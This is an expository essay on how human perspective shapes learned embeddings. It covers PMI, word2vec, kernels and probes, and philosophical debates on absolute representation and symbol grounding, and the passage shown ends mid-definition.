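# Human Perspective and Objective Structure in Learned Embeddings

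## What an embedding is, and how an observer can mark it

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model assigns to a word, an image or some other item, so that relations between items become relations between vectors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of "cat", whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the one for "kitten" and in a very different direction from the one for "truck". Language models, search engines and image recognisers all compute with embeddings.

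A model learns the numbers in an embedding by training on large collections of text, pictures and recordings. People produced most of that material and chose what to write or record. The vectors may therefore contain both structure from the world and structure from the people who described it, and the numbers alone don't show which is which. Following one pair of words from the text into the vectors helps show where human influence enters.

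### From counts to vectors

The simplest models give each word one fixed vector, called a static embedding, whatever sentence the word appears in. The best-known program for making static embeddings is word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It learns from co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often words appear near one another. A raw count is not much use, because "the" appears near everything. It is more useful to know how far the count departs from chance, which is usually measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI).

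Take 10,000 sentences. "Snow" occurs in 100 of them, "cold" in 200, and both words in 40. If the two had nothing to do with each other, about 1 percent of the "cold" sentences would mention snow by accident, which makes 2. The words actually meet 40 times, twenty times as often as chance predicts, and PMI is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(snow, cold) = ln [ P(snow, cold) / (P(snow) × P(cold)) ] = ln [ 0.004 / (0.01 × 0.02) ] = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

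If the two words had occurred together only twice, the value would be ln 1, or zero. Words that occur together less often than chance would predict get a negative value; *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) suggests "politics" and "cereal" as a likely pair.

The PMI of 3.0 is an estimate from a sample. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (Fan, 2026) derives a formula that puts the estimate's standard error at about 0.12. The formula treats observations as independent, though Fan acknowledges that they are not in real prose. With a tenth of the text and the same proportions, the PMI would still be 3.0, but the standard error would be about 0.37. So the vectors for things people seldom mention are based on little evidence.

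Word2vec's usual training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns to tell real word pairs from fake ones and never computes PMI. Each word has one vector for itself and a second for its role as a neighbour of other words. The program takes a real word-and-neighbour pair from the text and adds k fake pairs with randomly drawn neighbours. For each pair, it computes the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), turns the result into a probability that the pair is real, and adjusts the vectors to make its next guess a little better.

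In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. Put the snow and cold counts into their derivation, with k = 5. The pair turns up as a real one 40 times and as a fake one 5 × 2 = 10 times, so the best possible guess is odds of 4 to 1 that it is real. The dot product that yields those odds is ln 4, about 1.4, and ln 4 is ln 20 minus ln 5. In general:

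word vector · neighbour vector = PMI − ln k

Since k is the same for every pair, everything that distinguishes one pair from another in this formula comes from PMI.

The equality is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to vary independently. In practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533, which makes some 36 billion pairs, and their vectors had at most 1,000 entries. Vectors this short can't fit every pair exactly, and because the training objective gives more weight to frequent pairs, most of the error falls on rare ones. Fan trained 100-entry vectors on the much smaller Brown Corpus and found that dot products rose by only about 0.70 for each unit of PMI. The exact slope deserves little trust, because this is one small study and its abstract prints the ln k term with the wrong sign, but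 Levy and Goldberg would predict that vectors this short depart from the formula.

Researchers understand fairly well which patterns survive this compression. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), word2vec-type models keep the leading eigenvectors of a table similar to the PMI table, meaning the patterns that account for most of its contents. (The table's entries are close to PMI for weak associations and never exceed 2; "snow" and "cold" would score 1.8.) A pattern that many words share is large and survives. The season is one such pattern, since it affects "ski", "beach", "hurricane" and many other words. Longer vectors can also hold smaller patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to taxonomies, where the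 extra dimensions capture finer distinctions between kinds.

Large language models also recompute a word's vector from its context, so "May" the month and "may" the verb can have different vectors. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of that step, but they found the geometry their formulas predict inside large models too. The link to PMI also extends beyond text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a family of learners, including common ones for images, tends under idealised conditions toward vectors whose dot products equal PMI plus a constant. In each case the vectors summarise which things occurred together in the data, and how the data came about is a separate question.

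### Kernels and probes

A single vector means nothing by itself. Suppose a model gives two words the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), which have a dot product of 3. Rotating the whole space by ninety degrees turns them into (−1, 2) and (−1, 1). The coordinates change, but the dot product is still 3. Training doesn't favor any orientation, and it starts from random numbers, so if an engineer trains the same model twice on the same text, "cat" will point in a different direction each time. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the information lies entirely in the relations between vectors.

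For that reason researchers often describe a model by its kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of items in its embedding space. Huh and colleagues define the entry for two items as the dot product of their vectors. A thousand words give a table of a million entries, whether each vector contains a hundred numbers or four thousand. Researchers can therefore compare two models that have nothing else in common and study convergence, the growing similarity between the embedding spaces of independently trained models.

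A kernel relates items only to other items. To relate vectors to outside facts, researchers train a probe, a simple predictor that estimates a property from a model's vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for studying the layers of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the model's vector, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g turns the result into an answer. For example, a researcher could take the vectors of 200 cities, fit a probe to the January temperatures of 150 of them, and test it on the other 50. If the probe predicts those 50 temperatures well, January temperature is decodable from the vectors.

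A probe's success shows less than it may seem to, for reasons that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. A flexible probe can memorise its examples, so Hewitt and Liang proposed fitting it again to random labels and counting only how much better it scores on the real ones. Even when a probe has not memorised its examples, its success does not show that the model uses the property. Another limitation matters more for the question of human perspective, because someone has to name a property before anyone can probe for it. Probes therefore find the structure that people thought to look for, and would miss regularities we have no word for.

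### Four marks of the observer

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) distinguish the world from the data and describe an observation function that turns the world into data. For a network that reads handwritten digits, that function includes the people who drew the digits, their pens and the scanning. Most of the human influence on an embedding enters through this function. Human framing is the part of a representation that depends on what people mention, value, group together or can perceive. Each of these affects the representation in a different way.

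Selection is the choice of what to say or photograph. For example, snow might fall on a desert town on only one day in ten years. If the town's name occurs in 50 of the 10,000 sentences, and 10 of those report the snowfall, then the name and "snow" occur together 20 times as often as the 0.5 sentences expected by chance. Their PMI is 3.0, the same as for "snow" and "cold". The PMI with "cold" is high because of what snow is made of, while the PMI with the town's name is high because snowfall there makes the news. No model could distinguish these causes using the two entries alone, although neighbouring words such as "freak" or "record" might help. The gap between how often something happens and how often people say it is usually called reporting bias.

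Valuation marks things as good, shameful or dangerous. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained the network in Li and colleagues' review example to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They gave it no labels for approval, but one of its units learned to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it matched the best sentiment predictors of the time. The training text mixes facts about the product, such as how long a kettle takes to boil, with judgments such as "lovely", which are at least partly facts about the reviewer.

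People also draw the lines between kinds, the categories that an embedding has vectors for. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much this takes for granted. In Ramidi and Scharp's version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so these observations give no reason to prefer either word. English speakers nevertheless prefer "green", so a model trained on their texts will have a rich vector for "green" and at most a vector for "grue" as something philosophers talk about.

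An observer's vantage can also mark an embedding. Vantage includes the senses, scale, place and time from which people observe. An ordinary colour photograph records light between roughly 380 and 780 nanometres because human eyes can see that band. Ramidi and Scharp add that photographers mostly hold the camera at human eye level. A flying animal that could see ultraviolet light would collect different images of a meadow than people do.

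The distinction affects what a researcher can correct. They could spot the desert town at once from weather records and reweight the counts to match. Reweighting can't change the categories, because they determine which rows and columns the table has, and processing a photograph can't be relied on to restore light that the camera never recorded. Engineers also leave human marks through sensible decisions. For example, Levy and Goldberg dropped every word that occurred fewer than 100 times and counted only the two words on either side as neighbours.

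### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" has at least three meanings, and an embedding can satisfy one without the others, so calling whatever remains objective would be ambiguous.

Calling a representation objective may mean that it is accurate, in that it agrees with an independent measurement such as a thermometer reading. It may also mean that the representation is invariant, so that different observers arrive at it whatever their starting points, much as physicists look for quantities that stay the same when they change reference frames. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of temperature scales. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius is a rise from 41 to 50 Fahrenheit. Users of both scales agree that it got hotter, but only on the Celsius scale did it get "twice as hot". Finally, calling a representation objective may mean that what it represents is independent of any mind.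 Locke illustrated the contrast with an experiment. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The felt warmth depends on the person in a way that the motion of the molecules does not.

Agreement between embeddings does not show that they are accurate. The vector for "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, such as the words for serpents and monsters, even though dragons do not exist.

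A representation can be accurate and still use human categories. Karkada and colleagues found that the vectors of the months form a ring in calendar order. Suppose a probe read the average temperature of each month in Toronto from those vectors and came within a degree every time. Much of the representation's form would still come from people. The yearly cycle behind the ring comes from the Earth's orbit and the tilt of its axis, and any observer on the planet could find it, but the division into twelve months of unequal length comes from Rome. And if "ski" goes with "December" more than with "August", as Karkada and colleagues expect of English text, that reflects a Northern Hemisphere perspective, since New Zealanders ski in August.

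Objective structure, in the sense that experiments can get at, has to pass on both counts: it matches independent measurement, and observers unlike us would find it too. Mind-independence is a further claim, and it is easy to slide into it from the other two. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that embeddings share structure, take no position on whether the shared structure is accurate, and reject the idea that it captures reality at its most fundamental. (Fundamental is a stronger word again. Mountains presumably do not need minds, but few people think them fundamental.)

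Two questions follow. The practical question is whether anyone can use the available measurements to separate the human framing in a trained model's vectors from the objective structure. The question of principle is whether any representation, learned or not, could lack a perspective. Separating the two in practice would not settle the question of principle, because a team that corrected every count against the weather records would still be relying on somebody's decision about which weather to record.

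## Philosophical arguments about representation without a point of view

Philosophers disagreed about whether a representation could lack a point of view long before learned embeddings existed. They call such a representation absolute. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that knowledge depends on absolute representations being possible.

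### Williams's argument and his dilemma

Williams begins with the thought that knowledge is of "what is there anyway". If you know that there is milk in the fridge, the milk is there whether or not you know it.

Suppose that two people, A and B, both have knowledge of the same thing but represent it differently. They may be standing in different places, or they may use different but geometrically equivalent systems that both predict the movements of the planets correctly. Since both have knowledge, there must be a coherent account of why their representations differ and how each relates to the world. Whoever gives that account has to describe a larger part of the world that includes A, B and their representations. A or B could also do this, by standing back from their original view.

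But the larger description is itself a representation, with its own concepts and its own assumptions about the laws of nature. If it counts as knowledge, someone must be able to explain how it relates to any other description that counts as knowledge. Williams thinks we can have an adequate idea of a reality that is there anyway only if we can conceive of a representation in which all these others have a place. He calls this the absolute conception of reality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes it as a representation that includes, explains and interrelates all the others. Williams concludes that if knowledge is possible, the absolute conception must be possible too.

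He immediately raises a dilemma for this conclusion. If someone asks what the absolute conception is a conception of, we could answer "whatever all these representations represent". That answer is safe but empty, because it gives us nothing to compare A's and B's views with. If we instead describe the world in detail, perhaps in terms of particles and fields, we have produced one more representation, our own, with no independent way to show that it is the absolute one.

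According to Cottingham in *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* (2025), Descartes thought God resolved this difficulty by making the world a mathematically intelligible system and giving human minds the means to grasp it. Williams thought that Descartes's proofs of God failed, so he turned to C. S. Peirce, who identified the real with what investigators would agree on in the long run. Williams argues that they could agree on physical science because its concepts do not reflect anyone's local interests, tastes or senses. Such a description would include "mass" but not "green". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he adds that investigators very unlike us might arrive at the same conception, and he requires only that it be independent of our perspective "to the maximum degree".

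The philosopher John McDowell replied that the same dilemma applies to science. "Science" may mean whatever method gives access to reality, which is again empty, or what people do in particular laboratories, which is again tied to our point of view. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have the absolute conception already, but a weaker one to Williams, who argued only that the conception is possible.

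The first step of the argument may be weaker than the last. In the blog post *Williams' absolute conception* (2010), a philosophy lecturer preparing to teach the argument asks why anyone would need the larger story. If you know that Sootica the cat is in her basket, you already understand that her being there makes your belief true. You don't first have to work out how your belief relates to everyone else's. That seems right for a single belief, but the larger story becomes necessary when two accounts look incompatible and both seem correct, as can easily happen with two models trained on different texts.

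### Moore's argument from a single reality

A. W. Moore defends a similar conclusion in *Points of View* (1997), with a more exact definition. He defines a representation as anything whose content makes it true or false. A representation is absolute if its content can combine with the content of any other possible representation "by simple addition". Suppose Ann truly says "I am English" and Karl truly says "I am German". Nobody can combine these by saying "I am English and I am German". The word "I" has to be replaced with names first, which gives a sentence anyone can use, "Ann is English and Karl is German".

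Moore's argument rests on what he calls the Basic Assumption, that representations are of what is there anyway and that what is there is a single reality. If so, any two true representations are true of the same reality, and it must be possible in principle to say how that reality makes both of them true. Two representations from incompatible points of view can't simply be added together, so the combined account has to restate them in other terms. If the restatement still has a point of view, there may be another true representation that it can't simply be added to, and those two would need restating in turn. Only an absolute representation, one without a point of view, could avoid this in every case. Moore concludes that absolute representations are possible, though he doesn't claim that anyone has produced one or is likely to.

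Even if every pair of true representations fits into some larger one, there may be no single representation that includes them all. Similarly, any two places on Earth can appear on a flat map without a cut between them, but no flat map shows the whole globe without a cut somewhere. Moore's argument therefore needs a strong sense in which reality is one. His later essay *One World* uses the principle that two facts belong to the same world if and only if someone could express both from a single point of view, though he admits that he has no compelling argument for it.

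Some philosophers would reject the Basic Assumption. Moore describes a view he calls tensism, which holds that the fact that it is humid today can be expressed only today. If you say tomorrow "It was humid yesterday", you express a different fact, so every moment has a world of its own. Moore finds this view problematic but doesn't claim to refute it. Jerry Fodor points out in *Cat's whiskers*, his review of Moore in the London Review of Books, that the followers of Thomas Kuhn would not grant the assumption either, since Kuhn held that scientists with different theories in some sense live in different worlds. So Moore's argument is for people who already believe in one reality, including anyone who checks an embedding against thermometer readings.

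### "Every representation is made by someone"

People often object that no representation could be absolute, because somebody has to make it. Whoever chooses the words or builds the camera is in a particular place and has a particular language and interests.

All of that is true, but it concerns the maker, whereas Moore's definition concerns the content. Anyone who says "Jupiter is larger than Saturn" lives somewhere and has reasons for caring about planets. But someone in Lima could repeat the sentence next year, and it would still be true and would still combine with every other truth. "It is humid today" could be false if repeated in another place or on another day, so it does not combine with other truths in the same way. A representation can therefore have a maker with a perspective and no perspective in its content. The objection as people usually state it does not distinguish between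 the two.

A better version of the objection is that the maker's outlook may be part of the content. Perhaps what a word means depends on the inferences speakers make with it, and those inferences depend on how they see the world. Fodor thinks Moore accepts this theory of meaning and that it causes most of his trouble. It leads Moore toward the Kantian idea that all our representations share the viewpoint of knowers as such, an idea nobody can state without trying to step outside that viewpoint. Moore agrees that any attempt to state it is nonsense, but thinks we learn something from being tempted to try.

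Fodor argues that his cat has long whiskers even when nobody is looking. He finds this more obvious than any general principle about meaning that conflicts with it, so he would rather give up the principle. He also warns against treating words like "today" as subjective. Whether "It's raining" is true depends on where you say it, but whether it is raining there is a matter of fact. By contrast, there may be no fact about whether Callas was a better singer than Tebaldi. Fodor's reply works well against the claim that nothing is objective, but it leaves open whether observers unlike us would have the concept of a whisker, or would compare this cat's whiskers with those of other cats and call them long.

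The distinction between maker and content also helps with embeddings. A vector is neither true nor false, so by Moore's definition it is not a representation, but the claims that people read from vectors are representations. In the desert-town example, the town's name and "snow" occurred together in 10 sentences because newspapers report freak weather. Someone could read from these counts that the two occur together 10 times in this text. That is true, and an observer from another planet could check it. They could also conclude from the same counts that snow is as typical of this town as it is of cold weather, which is false. The journalists' choice of what to report causes this error but is not part of the content of the first claim, so a researcher has to say what an embedding is supposed to represent before asking whether it has a perspective.

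Counting also combines sentences without adjusting for where and when they were written, which Moore's example rules out. A program that reads "It is snowing here" in a January newspaper from Toronto and again in a July newspaper from Dunedin, New Zealand, adds both to the same totals without first replacing "here" with the name of a place. Neighbouring words may preserve the place and month, but if they don't, the totals no longer record where or when it snowed.

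### Invariance

In *Symmetry* (1952), the mathematician Hermann Weyl drew on physicists' search for invariant quantities to define objectivity as invariance under a group of transformations. A transformation can be a rule for converting one observer's description into another's.

The standard example comes from special relativity. A spaceship passes Earth at 0.6 times the speed of light, flashes a lamp as it passes, and flashes it again later. Measure time in years and distance in light-years, so that c, the speed of light, is 1. People on Earth find that the flashes are 5 years apart in time and 3 light-years apart in space, so t = 5 and x = 3. The following rule gives what the crew find, with v = 0.6:

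t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²) = (5 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 4

x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²) = (3 − 3) / 0.8 = 0

For the crew, the flashes are 4 years apart and happen in the same place, since the lamp has not moved relative to them. The crew and observers on Earth disagree about both the time and the distance between the flashes. But when they compute t² − x², observers on Earth get 25 − 9 = 16 and the crew get 16 − 0 = 16. A second ship travelling at the same speed in the opposite direction would find t = 8.5 and x = 7.5, which also gives 72.25 − 56.25 = 16. The square root of 16 is 4, the number of years the crew's clock measures between the flashes.

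The claim that t² − x² equals 16 contains no trace of the motion of the person who makes it, and all three parties can add it to whatever else they believe. Someone does have to measure a time and a distance from somewhere to get 16, and Weyl himself called the coordinate system the residue that remains when we try to eliminate the self. But that measuring is part of making the representation, and the content of the claim doesn't depend on who did it. Even the numbers the parties disagree about can be stated in a way that everyone can accept, because a claim stops being perspectival once it specifies the perspective it is about. "Relative to Earth, the flashes are 5 years apart" is just as true for the crew, so in this case relating perspectives to one another removes them.

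Testing objectivity by invariance works only with the right transformations. Before Einstein, physicists converted between observers in relative motion using a rule that gave every observer the same time between two events, so that time passed the test. In *Invariances* (2001), Robert Nozick argues that a fact is more objective if it is invariant under a wider range of transformations, and that scientists find out which transformations to admit as they find out the laws. He accepts that they can therefore be wrong about what is objective. He also lists more familiar marks of objectivity, such as access from different angles, agreement between people, and independence from what anyone believes or wants, and he thinks invariance explains why these go together.

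Invariance may mean little when the range of transformations is narrow, as an embedding's kernel shows. Rotating the space leaves every entry in the kernel unchanged, including the one for "snow" and the desert town. Rotation has nothing to do with what newspapers report, so invariance under rotation can't remove the effect of their reporting. A test for human framing needs transformations that change the observer, for example from journalists to weather stations, or from human eyes to a bee's. A model can also easily become invariant by discarding information, so a useless model that gave every word the same vector would pass any test of this kind.

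### Putnam's criticism of Williams

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the most detailed attack on the absolute conception, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. He finds three claims in Williams. First, the absolute conception uses only qualities that don't depend on how we are built, such as mass and charge. Second, it could help us explain how people come to have their local views and how they could come to have the absolute conception itself. Third, if scientists converge on it, they do so because things really are that way.

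Against the first claim, Putnam denies that colour depends on us in the way Williams thinks. He cites the philosopher Jonathan Westphal, who holds that a surface is green if it reflects little red light relative to light of other colours. This relation between a surface and light doesn't involve people. A colour-blind investigator could establish it with instruments, so "green" can pick out something that is there anyway, despite the word's human origin. Putnam's argument doesn't show that such an investigator would find greenness, however, because without colour vision they may have no reason to sort surfaces that way.

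The second claim depends on a comparison with optics. Elmer stands on a hill and Ermintrude looks tiny to him. From a plan of the hill and the laws of optics, anyone can work out why. Williams hopes to explain all local views in a similar way, using a perfected physics. Putnam objects that physics could at most predict which noises people make and which marks they write down. It could not explain how those noises and marks describe anything, because describing is not a notion that physics has. Without it, they are not views of the world at all, local or otherwise. Williams saw part of the difficulty and said that the absolute conception would help to explain these things to us, though not necessarily to alien investigators. Putnam replies that this makes it look as if there is an absolute conception only from our local perspective. (His better-known argument, that one could reshuffle what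 every word refers to and leave every sentence's truth value unchanged, is about reference.)

The third claim has a related problem. Converging means coming to agree in belief, which requires beliefs to have definite contents, and Williams doubted that they do. Putnam's later paper, *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'* (2002), argues that because Williams defines absoluteness in terms of convergence, which is a notion about meaning, at least one such notion would have to be absolute too.

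Williams protested that he had never believed that physics gives us the ultimate metaphysical truth. Putnam quotes him as saying he had only entertained the idea of a representation as independent as possible of the enquirers' local perspectives. Putnam answered that this was all he had meant by "the ultimate metaphysical truth".

Putnam's criticism seems to succeed against the ambitious part of Williams's view, in which the absolute conception accounts for its own existence. It doesn't affect the comparative part, because we can say without a physics of meaning that a description in terms of mass depends less on human senses than one in terms of how heavy things feel. *Is Knowledge What It Claims to Be?* (2013) also defends the absolute conception, "or something close enough to it", but distances itself from Williams's belief that philosophy can never be more than perspectival.

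Putnam also observes that nobody can define "supply" and "demand" in the language of physics, though economists have found laws about them. Much of what word embeddings capture is of this kind, including prices, marriages and insults. If only the vocabulary of physics counted as objective, most words in the dictionary would describe nothing objective. A weaker standard is more useful here. It counts something as objective if an outside observer could measure it and find errors in how an embedding represents it. House prices meet this standard, even though they exist only because people do.

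### Perspectivism and an argument from physics

Perspectivists believe that the world exists independently of us, but that science always describes it from some point of view. Ronald Giere starts from colour vision in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) and extends the idea to instruments. Infrared and gamma-ray telescopes produce different pictures of the Milky Way because each responds to only some of the radiation that reaches it, and neither picture shows the galaxy as it is in itself. Giere thinks theories are limited in the same way, so a scientist can claim at most that, according to a particular theory or instrument, the world is roughly a certain way.

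Anjan Chakravartty has replied that the facts behind such pictures are not perspectival. The galaxy causes an infrared detector to respond in one way and a gamma-ray detector in another, and this is true for everyone. This claim has the same form as "relative to Earth, the flashes are 5 years apart". Giere could rightly insist that we state even this claim within some theory, but that would show only that someone made the claim, unless he could also show that no other observer could accept it.

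Scientific models that contradict each other are a harder case. In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Michela Massimi discusses the atomic nucleus, which physicists model both as a drop of liquid and as particles moving almost independently in separate shells. Each model accounts for some of the evidence, but physicists cannot simply add the two together. Massimi regards models as tools that particular communities use to explore what is possible, and does not infer that there are two kinds of nucleus. She finds support for realism in the phenomena that hold up across many such communities. Her view is compatible with Moore's argument, which covers only true representations. If both models of the nucleus are idealisations, they are not counterexamples to it.

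A 2026 forum essay on the limits of universality uses physics to argue against the convergence hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. One premise is that observation is never passive. For example, a thermometer has to take heat from the water in a bath to measure its temperature, which changes that temperature.

The premise is correct, but the effect of the interaction need not remain in the result. If the bath is a litre of water at 40 degrees, and the thermometer starts at 20 degrees and takes as much heat to warm up as 10 grams of water, they settle at (1000 × 40 + 10 × 20) / 1010, or about 39.8 degrees. Anyone who knows the thermometer's starting temperature and heat capacity can work backwards from 39.8 to 40. The essay's argument is stronger for recordings whose makers nobody can correct for, such as ordinary photographs. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data,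 but all of it would still come through instruments that people designed.

The essay's other main premise is that physics has no single description from which all the others follow smoothly. Ray optics, for instance, predicts infinite brightness along the lines where light rays focus. Wave optics instead predicts fine fringes there, which physicists understand best by using ideas from both theories. The essay suggests that each scale may have its own ontology, or inventory of what exists, and that the descriptions may never merge into one.

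It supports this with entropy, which depends on how someone groups the detailed states of a system. In a textbook example, a partition separates one mole of one gas from one mole of another at the same temperature and pressure, and is then removed. A chemist who can distinguish the gases calculates that the entropy rises by 11.5 joules per kelvin, while one who can't calculates that it doesn't rise at all. Both are correct, and each can accept the other's result once they say which variables they used. Like the time between the flashes, entropy is relative to something one can specify. But here, unlike with the flashes, no further quantity settles which grouping to prefer. The problem of "grue" is whether data could ever settle such a choice.

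The essay and Putnam draw opposite conclusions from temperature. A gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have temperatures, though no single microscopic property is the temperature in both. The essay takes this to suggest that temperature is a useful summary at our scale and not a division that exists in nature. Putnam grants that the definition of temperature is a long list of alternatives, but points out that the concept appears in the most fundamental physical theories. Putnam's argument is stronger, because a property can exist at a large scale without depending on an observer. Heat flows between a hot gas and cooler radiation until their temperatures match, whether or not anyone is there to summarise them.

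If the essay is right about scales, the absolute conception may have to be a collection of overlapping descriptions rather than a single one. That would be a problem for the claim that all capable learners must end up with one representation, but it would not show that every description in the collection depends on a point of view. The essay is also more moderate than its premises might suggest, since it allows that convergence could hold across a wide range of scales that matter to people.

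### What a complete description would leave out

Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that even a complete absolute description of the world would leave something out. A bat finds its way by sonar, and presumably there is something it is like to perceive the world that way. (Biologists call the world as an animal perceives it the animal's Umwelt.) Scientists with quite different senses could understand a full description of the sound waves and the bat's brain. But to make a description accessible to every kind of observer, we have to move away from any particular point of view. Nagel argues that we then lose the character of the experience, which is tied to a particular point of view. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he concludes that viewing some parts of reality more objectively does not help us understand them better.

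David Lewis answered that a person who learns what an experience is like gains an ability, such as the ability to imagine or recognise it, and no new information. If he is right, the absolute description omits no facts. Either way, reading it will not teach someone how the bat's world feels. Locke's experiment with the two hands is similar. One can state the temperature of the water and the condition of each hand, but people also use "warm" for the feeling, including in the text from which a model learns the word. Human framing is therefore not always an error that researchers should correct. For example, removing all information about how people feel from the vector for "grief" would make it represent grief less well.

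Readers also could not learn from a complete description where they are in it. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he could express what he had now learned only by using the word "I". Learning it made him stop and fix the sack, whereas he could have believed any third-person description of the shopper without doing so.

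Bas van Fraassen applies the point to scientific models in *Scientific Representation* (2008). A visitor with a perfect map of a city can't use it without knowing where on the map she is. Printing her name at the right spot helps only if she knows that the name is hers. On Moore's view, the map need not be missing any fact, because it already shows what makes "I am at the station" true when she says it. Tensists, and philosophers who think the same way about "I" and "here", would disagree, but both sides can accept that she has to supply something herself before she can use the map.

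A kernel has the same limitation, since nobody can learn anything about Toronto from it without first knowing which row belongs to Toronto.

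## What connects a vector to the world

A person who reads the label on the Toronto row of a kernel can connect the row to the city because they already know that Toronto is a city in Canada. Without a reader, the numbers in that row are about the city only if something else connects them to it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word grounding for whatever makes a symbol or vector about something in the world.

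### Harnad's dictionary, with numbers in place of characters

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knows no Chinese could learn the language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would only give the learner more characters to look up. Harnad thought that the rule-following computer programs of the time were in the same position, because their symbols meant something only to the people who read the output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He hoped that neural networks could help solve it by connecting symbols to sensory input.

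Language models are neural networks, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that they face the same difficulty. A language model converts words into vectors, computes further vectors from those, and uses the results to assign a probability to each possible next word. Its vectors are less arbitrary than the old symbols, since "cat" and "kitten" end up close together, but that closeness doesn't connect either vector to an animal.

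Researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish. Referential grounding connects the word "dog" to dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements, and relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to ensure they mean the same thing by it. Epistemic grounding connects it to entries in a database. All except referential grounding connect a representation to other representations, whose meaning also needs explaining. Harnad's solution has this weakness too, because a picture of a dog inside a network is also a pattern of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding would solve the grounding problem.

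### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known argument that text can't supply the connection. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it notices which words occur in similar contexts and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

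The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it remembers how B answered similar messages and replies "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks, A asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey, and those intentions concern things outside language. The octopus has encountered only the expressions. Its earlier replies seemed meaningful because A made sense of them.

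The argument includes a prediction about behaviour that has held up badly. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But by 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière could point to newer models' plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their version of the story A may never notice the switch. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, since even a perfect correspondent might have no connection to coconuts. Researchers disagree about that claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

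### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus story assumes reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it could apply to, such as a stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or one that exists only online. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role.

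They think a model can learn these roles from text because people's concepts produced the text. Similarly, physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Physicists can also sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of only one, so it is hard to guess how much a text will reveal.

This is a convincing account of "stamp" and "justice". It also makes human framing part of what their vectors represent, because the roles are roles in human life. It works less well for "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of that concept, including what coconuts look like, but they also hold that a thinker with the right relations can work out what the concept refers to. That would help the octopus only if text revealed the relations and the relations determined what they are about.

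### What a perfect reader of text could learn

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study whether text can reveal the relations. They work with programming languages, where an expression's meaning is its value in a given context. Programmers often write tests asserting that two expressions have the same value, so code contains clues to its own meaning. Merrill and colleagues give their imaginary learner better evidence than these tests, an oracle that correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in any context.

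After finitely many questions, the learner has to produce a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, with no access to the oracle, must then be able to compare two representations and decide whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both can occur. Write [e | κ] for the value of expression e in context κ, μ(e) for the learner's representation of e, and δ for the comparison. The learner succeeds if, for all such expressions and contexts,

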